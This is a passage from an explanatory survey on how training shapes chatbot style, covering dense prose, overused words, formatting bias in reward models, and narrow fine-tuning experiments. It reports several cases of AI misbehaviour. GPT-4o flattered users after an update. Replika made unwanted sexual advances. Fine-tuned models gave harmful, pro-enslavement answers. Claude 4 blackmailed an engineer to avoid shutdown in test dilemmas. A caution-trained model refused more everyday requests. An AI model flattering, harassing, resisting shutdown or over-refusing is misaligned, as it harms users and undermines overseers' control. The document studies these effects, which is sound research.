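Saving tokens is the explanation with experimental support, and users have also proposed it. Wu and colleagues cite a Hacker News user who found GPT-6 Astra denser and more tiring than earlier GPT models, and guessed that it was saving tokens. But a Chinese reviewer quoted in the same survey found that Astra repeated its explanations and ideas in a popular-science piece, which uses more tokens. Some of the metaphors don't save tokens either. One GPT-5.6 model told the simulated user that "a song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy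 into a calendar item", and a plainer sentence could easily have been shorter.

Another possible explanation is that the style of a model's private reasoning carries over into its answers. Many recent models generate reasoning before answering, and training that rewards only the final result does nothing to keep that reasoning readable. The same weights then produce the answer, with the reasoning directly before it in the context. Olmo Think's results fit this explanation, but more densely written training examples could also account for them. A quick test would be to ask one model the same questions with reasoning switched on and off. If the answers were less dense with reasoning off, the reasoning text would be influencing them directly. If they stayed as dense, the habit would be in the weights and could have come from any of the sources discussed here.

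AI graders could also be responsible. Language models score open-ended answers in the training recipes for Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V4. A grader that can easily process a dense paragraph may not mark it down, and may even score it higher by treating density as a sign of expertise. Kernion's explanation is related, but it involves a model that has to understand the text rather than just score it. Nobody has published a test of whether AI graders prefer the features that Clark and colleagues counted.

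To separate these explanations, a developer would have to run an ablation for each one and measure the density of answers to everyday questions.

| Explanation | What the developer should vary | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| More mathematics and code | The share of such tasks, with no charge for length | Density rises with the share |
| Writing for other models | Whether a model or a person has to use the explanations | Density rises when the user is a model |
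| Saving tokens | The penalty per token | Density rises with the penalty |
| Private reasoning | Whether the model reasons before answering during training | The notes become dense first, and the answers follow |
| AI graders | Whether models or people score the answers | Density rises under the model graders |

Another test needs no new training. Clark and colleagues have thousands of sentences paired with plainer paraphrases. A developer could discard the bad paraphrases and run the remaining pairs through its own reward models, as OpenAI did when it compared the scores of answers with and without goblins. If the denser originals scored higher, the rewards would be a likely cause. If both versions scored the same, the developer could look next at its length penalties and examples.

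The dense features may have more than one cause. They appeared in models from four companies, so tasks used only at Anthropic cannot explain all of them. The other companies may have trained on similar tasks or under similar length limits, or their models may have learned from Claude's text. Wu and colleagues describe similar complaints about coined expressions and convoluted sentences in DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Some users blamed distillation from another model, which the survey treats as speculation. Kernion's account is the best available for Claude, because Kernion was involved in the training and the account fits the date when the complaints began. There is no comparable statement for the other companies' models.

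### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Both companies responded to the complaints in September 2026. OpenAI published a note on the writing of GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Wu and colleagues summarise the note as addressing stock terminology, awkward phrasing and low-value detail. It illustrates the improvements with selected side-by-side examples, which do not show how often the problems still occur. *AI Tells* (2026), a study of word choice by the marketing agency Graphite, found that GPT models were moving further from human writing and Claude models were moving closer to it.

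Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, addresses users' feedback about opaque phrasing and jargon, and puts the main point earlier. Kernion attributed the improvement to a better balance between the rewards. Clark and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on nearly all their measures of difficulty. According to figures in Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente*, its answers were also slightly longer on average, as one would expect if plainer wording takes more tokens.

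Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents the model as a leader in coding. Kernion said he had not been this happy with a model's writing since Opus 4.6, though IT之家 adds that this does not put Opus 5.5 ahead of the older model. Strong coding ability therefore does not have to come with dense prose. That supports Kernion's claim that a company can offset the effect, but it doesn't confirm his account of its cause, because rewarding plain explanations would probably help whether the density came from mathematics, length penalties, private notes or AI graders.

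## How do the tastes of raters and users shape a chatbot's style?

Models now grade many of the answers used in tuning, but people still supply much of the reward, either as paid raters or as users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If raters slightly favour certain words, layouts or compliments over thousands of choices, tuning can make the model use them routinely, even if no rater wanted that.

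### Words that raters may favour

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the base version of a small Llama model with its tuned version. They gave each model the first half of each of about 10,000 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and had it write the rest. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

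Some of these increases are less reliable than others. "Nuanced" rose by more than 8,000 percent, but from only one or two occurrences, and "radar" made the list because several of the abstracts were about radar. The overall pattern is more reliable. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

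The comparison cannot show which part of tuning was responsible, because the tuned model had also been through SFT, tool-use training and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause word overuse. That argument is weak, since example answers written by an older chatbot would carry the words it overuses into SFT. Because the comparison left the cause open, Juzek and Ward ran a second test of whether raters prefer text containing the words on their list.

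For this they gave every text a score:

score = sum, over all its words, of (percentage rise from base to tuned model ÷ 1,000)

"Revolutionize", which rose by 1,160 percent, adds 1.16 to the score, and "of", which rose by 2 percent, adds almost nothing. The tuned model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded versions that were too long or too short, or that contained any of 21 notorious words such as "delve". They paired the highest-scoring version of an abstract with the lowest-scoring one and kept 30 pairs. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

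They recruited 400 people from countries where companies often hire raters, 90 percent of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters chose the high-scoring version 52.4 percent of the time. By a simple test, that result would be very unlikely if they had chosen at random (p < 0.01).

That test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but they tested whether the 52.4 percent differs from zero, when they should have tested whether it differs from 50 percent, which would mean no preference. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of at least 2.4 points in either direction would arise by chance about 13 percent of the time. The evidence for a preference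 is therefore suggestive at best.

Raters chose the high-scoring version 54.5 percent of the time in pairs without "nuanced", but only 46.6 percent of the time in pairs where that version contained the word. Juzek and Ward, who had not planned this comparison, suggest that people may have noticed the word and disliked it, as they do "delve".

If the preference is real, tuning could magnify it considerably. Under the reward-model formula given earlier, a preference of 52.4 to 47.6 corresponds to a score difference of log(52.4/47.6), or 0.096. As with the length penalty, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of the preferred version by e^(0.096/β). The table uses values of β from published experiments.

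| Strength of the KL penalty (β) | Odds of the preferred version multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.04 | 11 |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 |

Real training usually stops well before this optimum, and a reward model may not learn such a slight preference accurately. Still, a habit that barely affects the ratings could become obvious in the chatbot's answers.

It is unclear why raters would favour these words. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. They also note that raters tend to be young and that most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations from the more popular one, that the raters speak a different variety of English.

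### Did "delve" come from Nigerian English?

"Delve" was the best-known verbal tic of early ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. In abstracts they generated with GPT-3.5, the rate was 183. GPT-4o mini, a newer model, apparently had a different tic. It used "delves" only 23 times per million words but "underscores" 1,049 times, compared with 60 for GPT-3.5. The prompts differed slightly, which may explain part of the change.

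In an April 2024 Guardian column, the journalist Alex Hern wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that African workers had put it into the examples they wrote for ChatGPT. This explanation is right only if the word is more common in Nigerian English, Nigerian workers did much of the tuning, and the model picked up their English.

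The evidence on Nigerian usage is mixed. Juzek and Ward searched samples of English from many countries and found no variety in which their 21 overused words stood out, but most of the samples had only about a million words, too few to measure a rare word well. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, used a large news corpus and found "delve into" most often in several Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. This counts against "delve" being distinctively Nigerian, but Nigerians could still use it more than the British or Americans do, which is what Hern claimed. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as common in a Nigerian corpus as in an American one, based on only five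 Nigerian occurrences.

It is also uncertain who the raters were. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes OpenAI's raters as mostly Filipino and Bangladeshi, citing earlier work. Little is public about the raters for later models.

Chooi tested whether a model picks up its raters' English. Scale AI, a company that supplies raters to AI developers, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Meta probably used Scale AI for both, so Nigerian raters may have helped tune Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1. Chooi compared each model's two-word sequences with those in American and Nigerian texts, before and after tuning. Tuning moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. Tuned Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", which fits the formal English taught in Nigerian schools.

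"Delve" does not follow that pattern. It appeared 7 times in about 224,000 two-word sequences from tuned Llama 2 and 12 times in about 244,000 from tuned Llama 3.1. If Nigerian raters had been the main source of the word, it should have become rarer after the platform closed. Chooi rightly says the counts are too small to settle the question. Meta also changed other parts of the tuning between the two models, and the Nigerian and American corpora contain different kinds of text, so even the broader shift in style may have another cause.

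However, direct evidence suggests that raters dislike "delve". In 2024, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between versions of abstracts. When one version had "delve" in its first sentence, participants preferred the version without the overused words. Many people associated the word with ChatGPT by then, so the result is weak evidence of what raters liked in 2022.

The Nigerian explanation therefore remains unproven, but it has affected people who write this way. According to Ugwuanyi, the investor Paul Graham called "delve" a sign that ChatGPT had written an email, and Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school.

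Human feedback has become a common explanation for whole constructions too. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted contrasts such as "This is not a course. It is a journey" in texts by three Claude models. The models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words in speeches, compared with 14.9 for humans, but only 1.3 times in informal answers to questions, compared with 8.2 for humans. Neither difference would remain significant after correction for the seven genres tested, and the human speeches were mostly very old. But if raters had simply trained the models to use emphatic contrasts, the informal answers should have contained more of them too. Boggia acknowledges that the link to human feedback is an inference, since the study included no base models for comparison.

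### How a few lists can change a reward model

The effect of preferences on style is much better documented for formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first examined existing preference data. In nearly 50,000 comparisons by users of a public chatbot-testing site, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. Winning answers also had more lists, bold type and exclamation marks. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, so these averages don't prove that raters like length for its own sake.

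To isolate the effect of formatting, the researchers removed a single feature from answers that contained it. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 89.5 percent of pairs, with emojis in 86.75 percent and with a list in 75.75 percent. An unbiased judge would have chosen each about 50 percent of the time. When people compared answers, emojis gave no clear advantage. A chatbot that overuses emojis may therefore have learned to do so from a model judge whose preferences differ from its users'.

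Zhang and colleagues then measured how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They removed every pair containing lists from a preference dataset, added a small number of pairs in which the answer with a list won, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

| Added pairs favouring lists | How often the reward model prefers the version with a list |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
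| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

Most of the change came from the first 0.14 percent, which was at most about 100 pairs. The preference for lists was easy to learn because the two answers in each added pair differed only in the list, and no other pair in the dataset contained a list that lost. A small amount of biased data can therefore be enough when nothing contradicts it, but in ordinary data some badly chosen lists would lose and weaken the preference.

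A reward model that gives higher scores to lists can affect the answer to any request, because training can raise the score more easily by changing an answer's layout than by improving its advice. Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to tune Llama 3 models, then counted lists and bold type in answers to a separate set of general requests. Both became more common, even with the reward model trained without biased pairs. The effect was stronger when training repeatedly collected and scored new answers from the model as it changed. One round of such training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as training on 60,000 prompts with answers collected only once at the start, and later rounds added more.

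These lists don't count as spread in the sense used here, because the reward model scored every answer. The reward model had already generalised from a few pairs to requests outside its training data. A developer who checked only the chatbot's training prompts would find nothing unusual.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the bias by deleting every pair in which an answer used bold type or a list, but this discarded 57 percent of the data and made the reward model worse at judging chat, safety and reasoning. A better method trained the reward model to give two scores, one for quality and one for formatting. The two scores together had to predict people's choices, and training penalised any correlation between the quality score and the number of lists or bold words. This cut the preference for bold type from 89 percent to 50.5, and for lists from 92.5 to 53, with little loss of accuracy.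 But the developer has to name each feature in advance, so the method would not have caught a preference for goblins that nobody had suspected. The Olmo 3 team's 100-token limit on length differences has the same weakness.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had therefore changed the model's advice as well as its tone.

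OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). In it, the company said it had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and memory. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

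A made-up example shows how a modest increase in a new reward's weight can change which answer training favours. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.5 points higher. If the ratings count half as much as the main reward, they add only 0.25 points for flattery, and the frank answer still wins. If they count seven tenths as much, they add 0.35, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

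Users' ratings are likely to favour agreement. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and others of preference data and several early chatbots, in which answers that matched a user's stated view often earned higher ratings. They also describe three experiments by Cheng and others, with 2,405 participants, in which validating advice made people less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict. Participants still trusted and preferred the assistants that gave it. Users give a thumbs-up based on how they feel when they read an answer, before the advice has had any effect.

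Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that training had just rewarded, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well whether or not its advice had improved.

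The only warning came from staff who spent time talking with the model. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback replaced the whole model, so users also lost whatever the update had improved.

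OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to let concerns about personality block a release even when user trials looked good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to let users choose among default personalities, the kind of option that later led to the Nerdy reward.

The case is good evidence that a change in rewards can alter a chatbot's default style, though OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It reported no ablation, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes. OpenAI also said that a user's stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

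It is weaker evidence of spread because users can rate almost any answer, so the new reward may have favoured agreement directly in every kind of conversation. If most ratings came from one kind of conversation, such as personal advice, flattery in answers about code or cooking would be a better sign that the style had spread. OpenAI has not said which conversations the ratings came from.

### Replika and the missing training data

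Luka advertises its companion chatbot, Replika, as a supportive friend. Some users have complained that it makes unwanted sexual advances, even when they have chosen a friend or sibling setting. This may be because Luka trained the model on chats with users who wanted romance and the style then spread to its chats with everyone else, but the public evidence doesn't establish this.

For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 Google Play reviews from 2017 to 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out 1,040 that seemed to describe sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human readers confirmed 800 of them, or 2.3 percent of the negative reviews. The readers did not check all the remaining reviews for complaints the model had missed. Users also choose whether to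 write a review, so the figure doesn't measure how many of them experienced harassment.

Of the 800 complaints, 177 described advances that continued after the user had objected, and 85 described failures of safety features, including downvotes, commands to stop and relationship settings. If a chatbot flirts even when set to act as a sibling, a romantic style may have spread, or the setting may never have had much influence on the model.

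Afsaneh Razi, one of the researchers, links the behaviour to training data. In Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, she says it is "likely happening because companies are using their own user data" without screening out harmful interactions. This is an inference, since the researchers examined reviews and had no access to Luka's training data. There is some support for it in a statement by Luka's chief executive that by August 2021 Replika used its own version of GPT-2, tuned on user feedback. If many of those users rewarded flirting, their ratings could have outweighed the downvotes of people who disliked it.

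Other causes fit the reviews at least as well. In 93 of them, users described romantic or sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription, sometimes with a blurred photograph. A sales feature could produce these messages even if the model had learned nothing from other users' chats. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies. The share of reviews with such complaints peaked that December, when Luka extended erotic selfies to male avatars, and complaints fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. The earliest complaints date from 2017, more than two years before Replika began using GPT-2, so tuning that model on user feedback cannot explain all of them.

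## How far do the effects of training on one tone or topic reach?

In the cases described so far, the companies changed several things at once and published no ablation. Outside researchers can run a cleaner test by taking a finished chatbot, training it further on a small dataset with one unusual property, and comparing it with the original. In some experiments, training on a tone or topic changed how accurate a chatbot was, what advice it gave and which tasks it chose. In others, the training changed little outside the setting it covered.

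### A warmer tone and more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier chatbot is less accurate. They started with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public and drew equal numbers of six kinds, including factual questions, technical questions, requests for advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused. The final set had 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply with more empathy, validation and informal language, and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged.

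The researchers then used SFT to train five models on the warm replies: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They measured a text's warmth by how much more likely it was to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after its second pass.

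The tests had 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The study's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but the average across models and tasks was 7.4 points when the questions had no added context. The abstract's range must therefore describe the models and conditions with the largest effects.

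The researchers repeated the questions with an added sentence about the user's feelings (such as sadness), the user's relationship with the chatbot, or how much depended on the answer. In some versions, the user also said they believed a wrong answer.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.2 |
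| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The 12.1-point figure comes from a calculation in which the gap was 6.8 points with nothing added. The warm models did worst in situations where a kind person might hesitate to correct someone. They were not reacting to just any emotion, since anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference.

Standard benchmarks showed almost no sign of the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these tests would have concluded that the training had changed only the tone. OpenAI's automated tests had similarly looked good before the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

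Any further training can damage a model, so as a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Length doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors either. Warm answers were shorter, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect of warm training only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

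The models could have learned inaccuracy from the rewritten replies if GPT-4o softened facts as it warmed the tone. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals, but even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6 percent of the full set could have been faulty. The cold control doesn't rule this out, since making a reply blunt gives no reason to soften its facts. When the researchers asked three of the original models for warmth in the system prompt, accuracy also tended to fall, though the drop was smaller and less consistent. Faulty training examples can't explain that result, because this test involved no training.

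The warm tone did not spread in the sense used here, because the examples covered every kind of request. The inaccuracy did go beyond the training, since no example was meant to teach it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth often conflicts with honesty in human conversation, so a model that has learned from human text may adopt both the warm tone and the white lies that go with it.

### Practice in one format

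Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, trained a model on styles that the user had asked for, whereas the warmth experiment applied a single tone to everything. They took 1,000 instructions, removed any words about format, and added a phrase such as "Create a list to" or "Write a poem to". GPT-4o wrote the example answers. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on one style at a time, then tested each copy on new requests in that style and in others. A judge model compared its answers with GPT-4o's, with a correction for length.

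Training on lists or poems improved the model's answers to requests for that style. In a later experiment with 10,000 examples of each style, the model's win rate against GPT-4o rose by 8.6 percentage points for lists and 16.8 for poems. But a model trained on one style generally became worse at following instructions in other styles. Adding examples with no requested style to the training data reduced the gain in the trained style.

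The models also became more willing to answer harmful requests, although all the training examples were harmless. The effect was stronger when a request asked for an answer in the trained style. Training on lists had the largest effect overall and weakened safety in other styles too, while training on a varied mixture of styles had the smallest effect.

In these results, training on one format made models worse at other tasks. We can't tell whether the format itself spread, because the researchers measured the quality of the answers and not the number of unrequested lists. Counting those lists would help show whether a model that scores worse on poems is writing lists instead of verse or just writing worse poems.

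### From insecure code to harmful advice

Narrow training can also change a model's apparent character. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not warn the user. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazi ideology and the claim that AI should enslave humans.

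The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, 20 percent of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50 percent, and in weaker models the effect almost disappeared. The researchers selected these questions, and another model judged the answers, so the percentages don't measure how often everyday questions would get harmful answers.

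In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Because the insecure code was identical, the number of insecure examples can't explain the result by itself. Betley and colleagues suspect that the implied intent matters. An assistant that hides a flaw in code for a user who trusts it is acting maliciously, and the model may learn to be malicious as well as to write insecure code.

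If style worked the same way, a manner of speaking would spread less when the prompt gave a reason for it. OpenAI's goblins are a partial counterexample, because the Nerdy prompt called for playful language, yet goblins still appeared in answers written without that prompt. But the prompt never mentioned goblins, so it gave less reason for them than for the playfulness.

Harmless training data can also have a broad effect. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025) in which a model trained on archaic bird names shifted towards a nineteenth-century persona. Old names are evidence of when a writer lived, just as hidden flaws are evidence of a programmer's motives. In both experiments, the model seems to have learned what sort of author would produce such examples.

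RL can have similar effects. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual textbook payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. The model played against a cooperative opponent and learned to defect.

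After RL taught the model to defect in a game, it behaved more selfishly in other tests than it had before. These included the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another; a measure of how someone weighs their own gains against other people's; and a questionnaire on narcissism. All three concern the self and others, so they are more closely related to defection than political views are to code. Comparing this model with one that RL had taught to cooperate would help show whether the change came from learning to defect or from RL on a game in general.

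### What a chatbot picks up from characters in stories

In the code experiment, the model learned from example answers written in the assistant's voice. *Story Imprinting* tested whether a chatbot can also pick up habits from fictional characters. The researchers generated 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for everyday advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes rude, and the helper responds with subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. In the other 5,900, everyone stays polite and the advice is good.

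The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write these stories on request. They then tested it in ordinary conversations about situations that had not appeared in the stories, with another model playing the user. The chatbot gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9 percent of the time. The habit therefore came from 1.7 percent of the examples, and a test with only polite users would have missed it.

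Another experiment used stories that imply a helper's tastes without any character stating them. In one set of 4,000 stories, the helper's body language suggests that they like spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support. Another set reverses these preferences, and a neutral set suggests neither. The helper gives good advice in all three. The researchers trained the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 on one set at a time, then asked it to choose between tasks.

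| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films and books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The neutral stories are the fairest comparison, because training on any stories can shift the results a little. Compared with them, training on a liking for spreadsheets raised the choice of spreadsheets by 23 points and the choice of logic puzzles, a related task that never appeared in training, by 25. Training on a dislike of spreadsheets lowered the choice of spreadsheets by 27 points but the choice of puzzles by only 4. The paper does not explain why the liking spread to puzzles so much more than the dislike did.

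The researchers also tested which characters influence a chatbot most. They trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about helpful people and 4,000 about dismissive ones. In the stories, the helpful characters start talking about bees when told not to do something, and the dismissive ones start talking about crows. They also ran the experiment with the bees and crows swapped. The chatbot showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 percent.

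The chatbot learned more from the characters who resembled it. Both groups had the same number of stories, so the difference did not come from the amount of data. This result fits the idea that training attaches habits to a persona. The same pattern appeared when the habits were ways of speaking, with one group talking like pirates and the other in Shakespearean English.

Some resemblances are hard to foresee. In another set of stories, the helpers differed only in the university named on their mugs, clothes and diplomas. GPT-4.1 picked up the habits of helpers from elite universities 49.6 percent of the time and those of the other helpers 21.7 percent of the time. A developer checking data for unwanted habits would be unlikely to sort it by the characters' universities.

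These stories were all synthetic and were the entire training set, whereas a company's other data would dilute them. Tests of dilution had mixed results. Simple triggered habits survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat data. But the advantage of the helpful characters was much weaker in a base model trained on text closer to its original mixture.

### Spread that developers want

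A company can't train a chatbot on every situation it will meet, so it depends on good behaviour spreading to the rest. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested how well this works at OpenAI. They generated conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, to test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and caution about risk. Each conversation had its own rubric. These conversations made up 5 percent of the training data in one RL run, while a comparison run used the same computing power and only the standard data.

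The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests that others had designed for different purposes. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the tests showed a statistically significant improvement and three a significant decline. The average gain was smaller, 3.6 points, on the 16 tests that drew on real use of OpenAI's products, and that figure is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

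To test whether the effect spreads across topics, the researchers trained another model with health conversations as its only trait data. It improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. On programming tasks designed to encourage cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

Different topics may involve the same traits. Training a model with a rubric that rewards admitting uncertainty about a medical study could also help it with an impossible programming task. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and regard it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies lie behind many kinds of good behaviour.

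They also checked whether the conversations or the rewards had made the difference. A control model trained on the same conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions, did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. The model with the trait rewards improved significantly on seven. Both models were trained on the same mixture of topics, so, as with the goblins, counting conversations by type would not have revealed the difference.

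Some of the spread was less welcome, because rewarding caution in difficult cases can also make a chatbot slightly more reluctant in easy ones. The trait model refused 2.7 percent of everyday requests, compared with 1.5 percent for the comparison model. On the alignment tests, where refusing is sometimes right, refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent. The extra refusals don't account for the trait model's better scores, because it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only answers in which neither model had refused.

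A model's earlier training also seems to affect how far a new habit spreads. The researchers trained models to give bad medical advice, then compared one that had previously been through RL trait training with one that had been through no RL. Their scores on a health test fell by similar amounts, 0.31 points for the trait-trained model and 0.35 for the other. On a general test of misalignment, the trait-trained model's score fell by only 0.08, against 0.36. Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the effects spread much less in the trait-trained one. Because the other model had no RL, any long RL run might have limited the spread as much.

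### Training that stays narrow

Behaviour learned in one kind of conversation does not always carry over to other settings, even when that kind dominates the safety training. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chat, and it did not carry over well to tasks in which the model acts on its own through software tools.

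The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the test, with answers in which the model behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons, it fell to about 3 percent, and with a larger set of such answers, to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

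A quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, worked better. About 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader assessment. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the team skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

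The same model generalised well from one set of good examples and poorly from another. Kutasov and colleagues think teaching the reasons for an action works better than showing the action alone. That can't be the whole explanation, because the best of the examples that resembled the test also gave reasons. The advice conversations may have covered a wider range of problems, or the test-like dilemmas may have been so similar to one another that the model learned to recognise the setting.

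The format of the training examples affects how far both harmful and good behavior spread. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model that had been told to be "evil and misaligned", but left that instruction out of the training data. GPT-4o gave harmful answers most often when the questions were formatted like the training examples. Likewise, the models trained on insecure code gave more harmful answers when they had to reply as code. At Anthropic, adding descriptions of software tools to chat training made Claude behave better in tasks that used tools, even though the tools didn't help with the training requests. A habit can therefore be much stronger in settings that resemble its training, and a test in plain chat may underestimate it.

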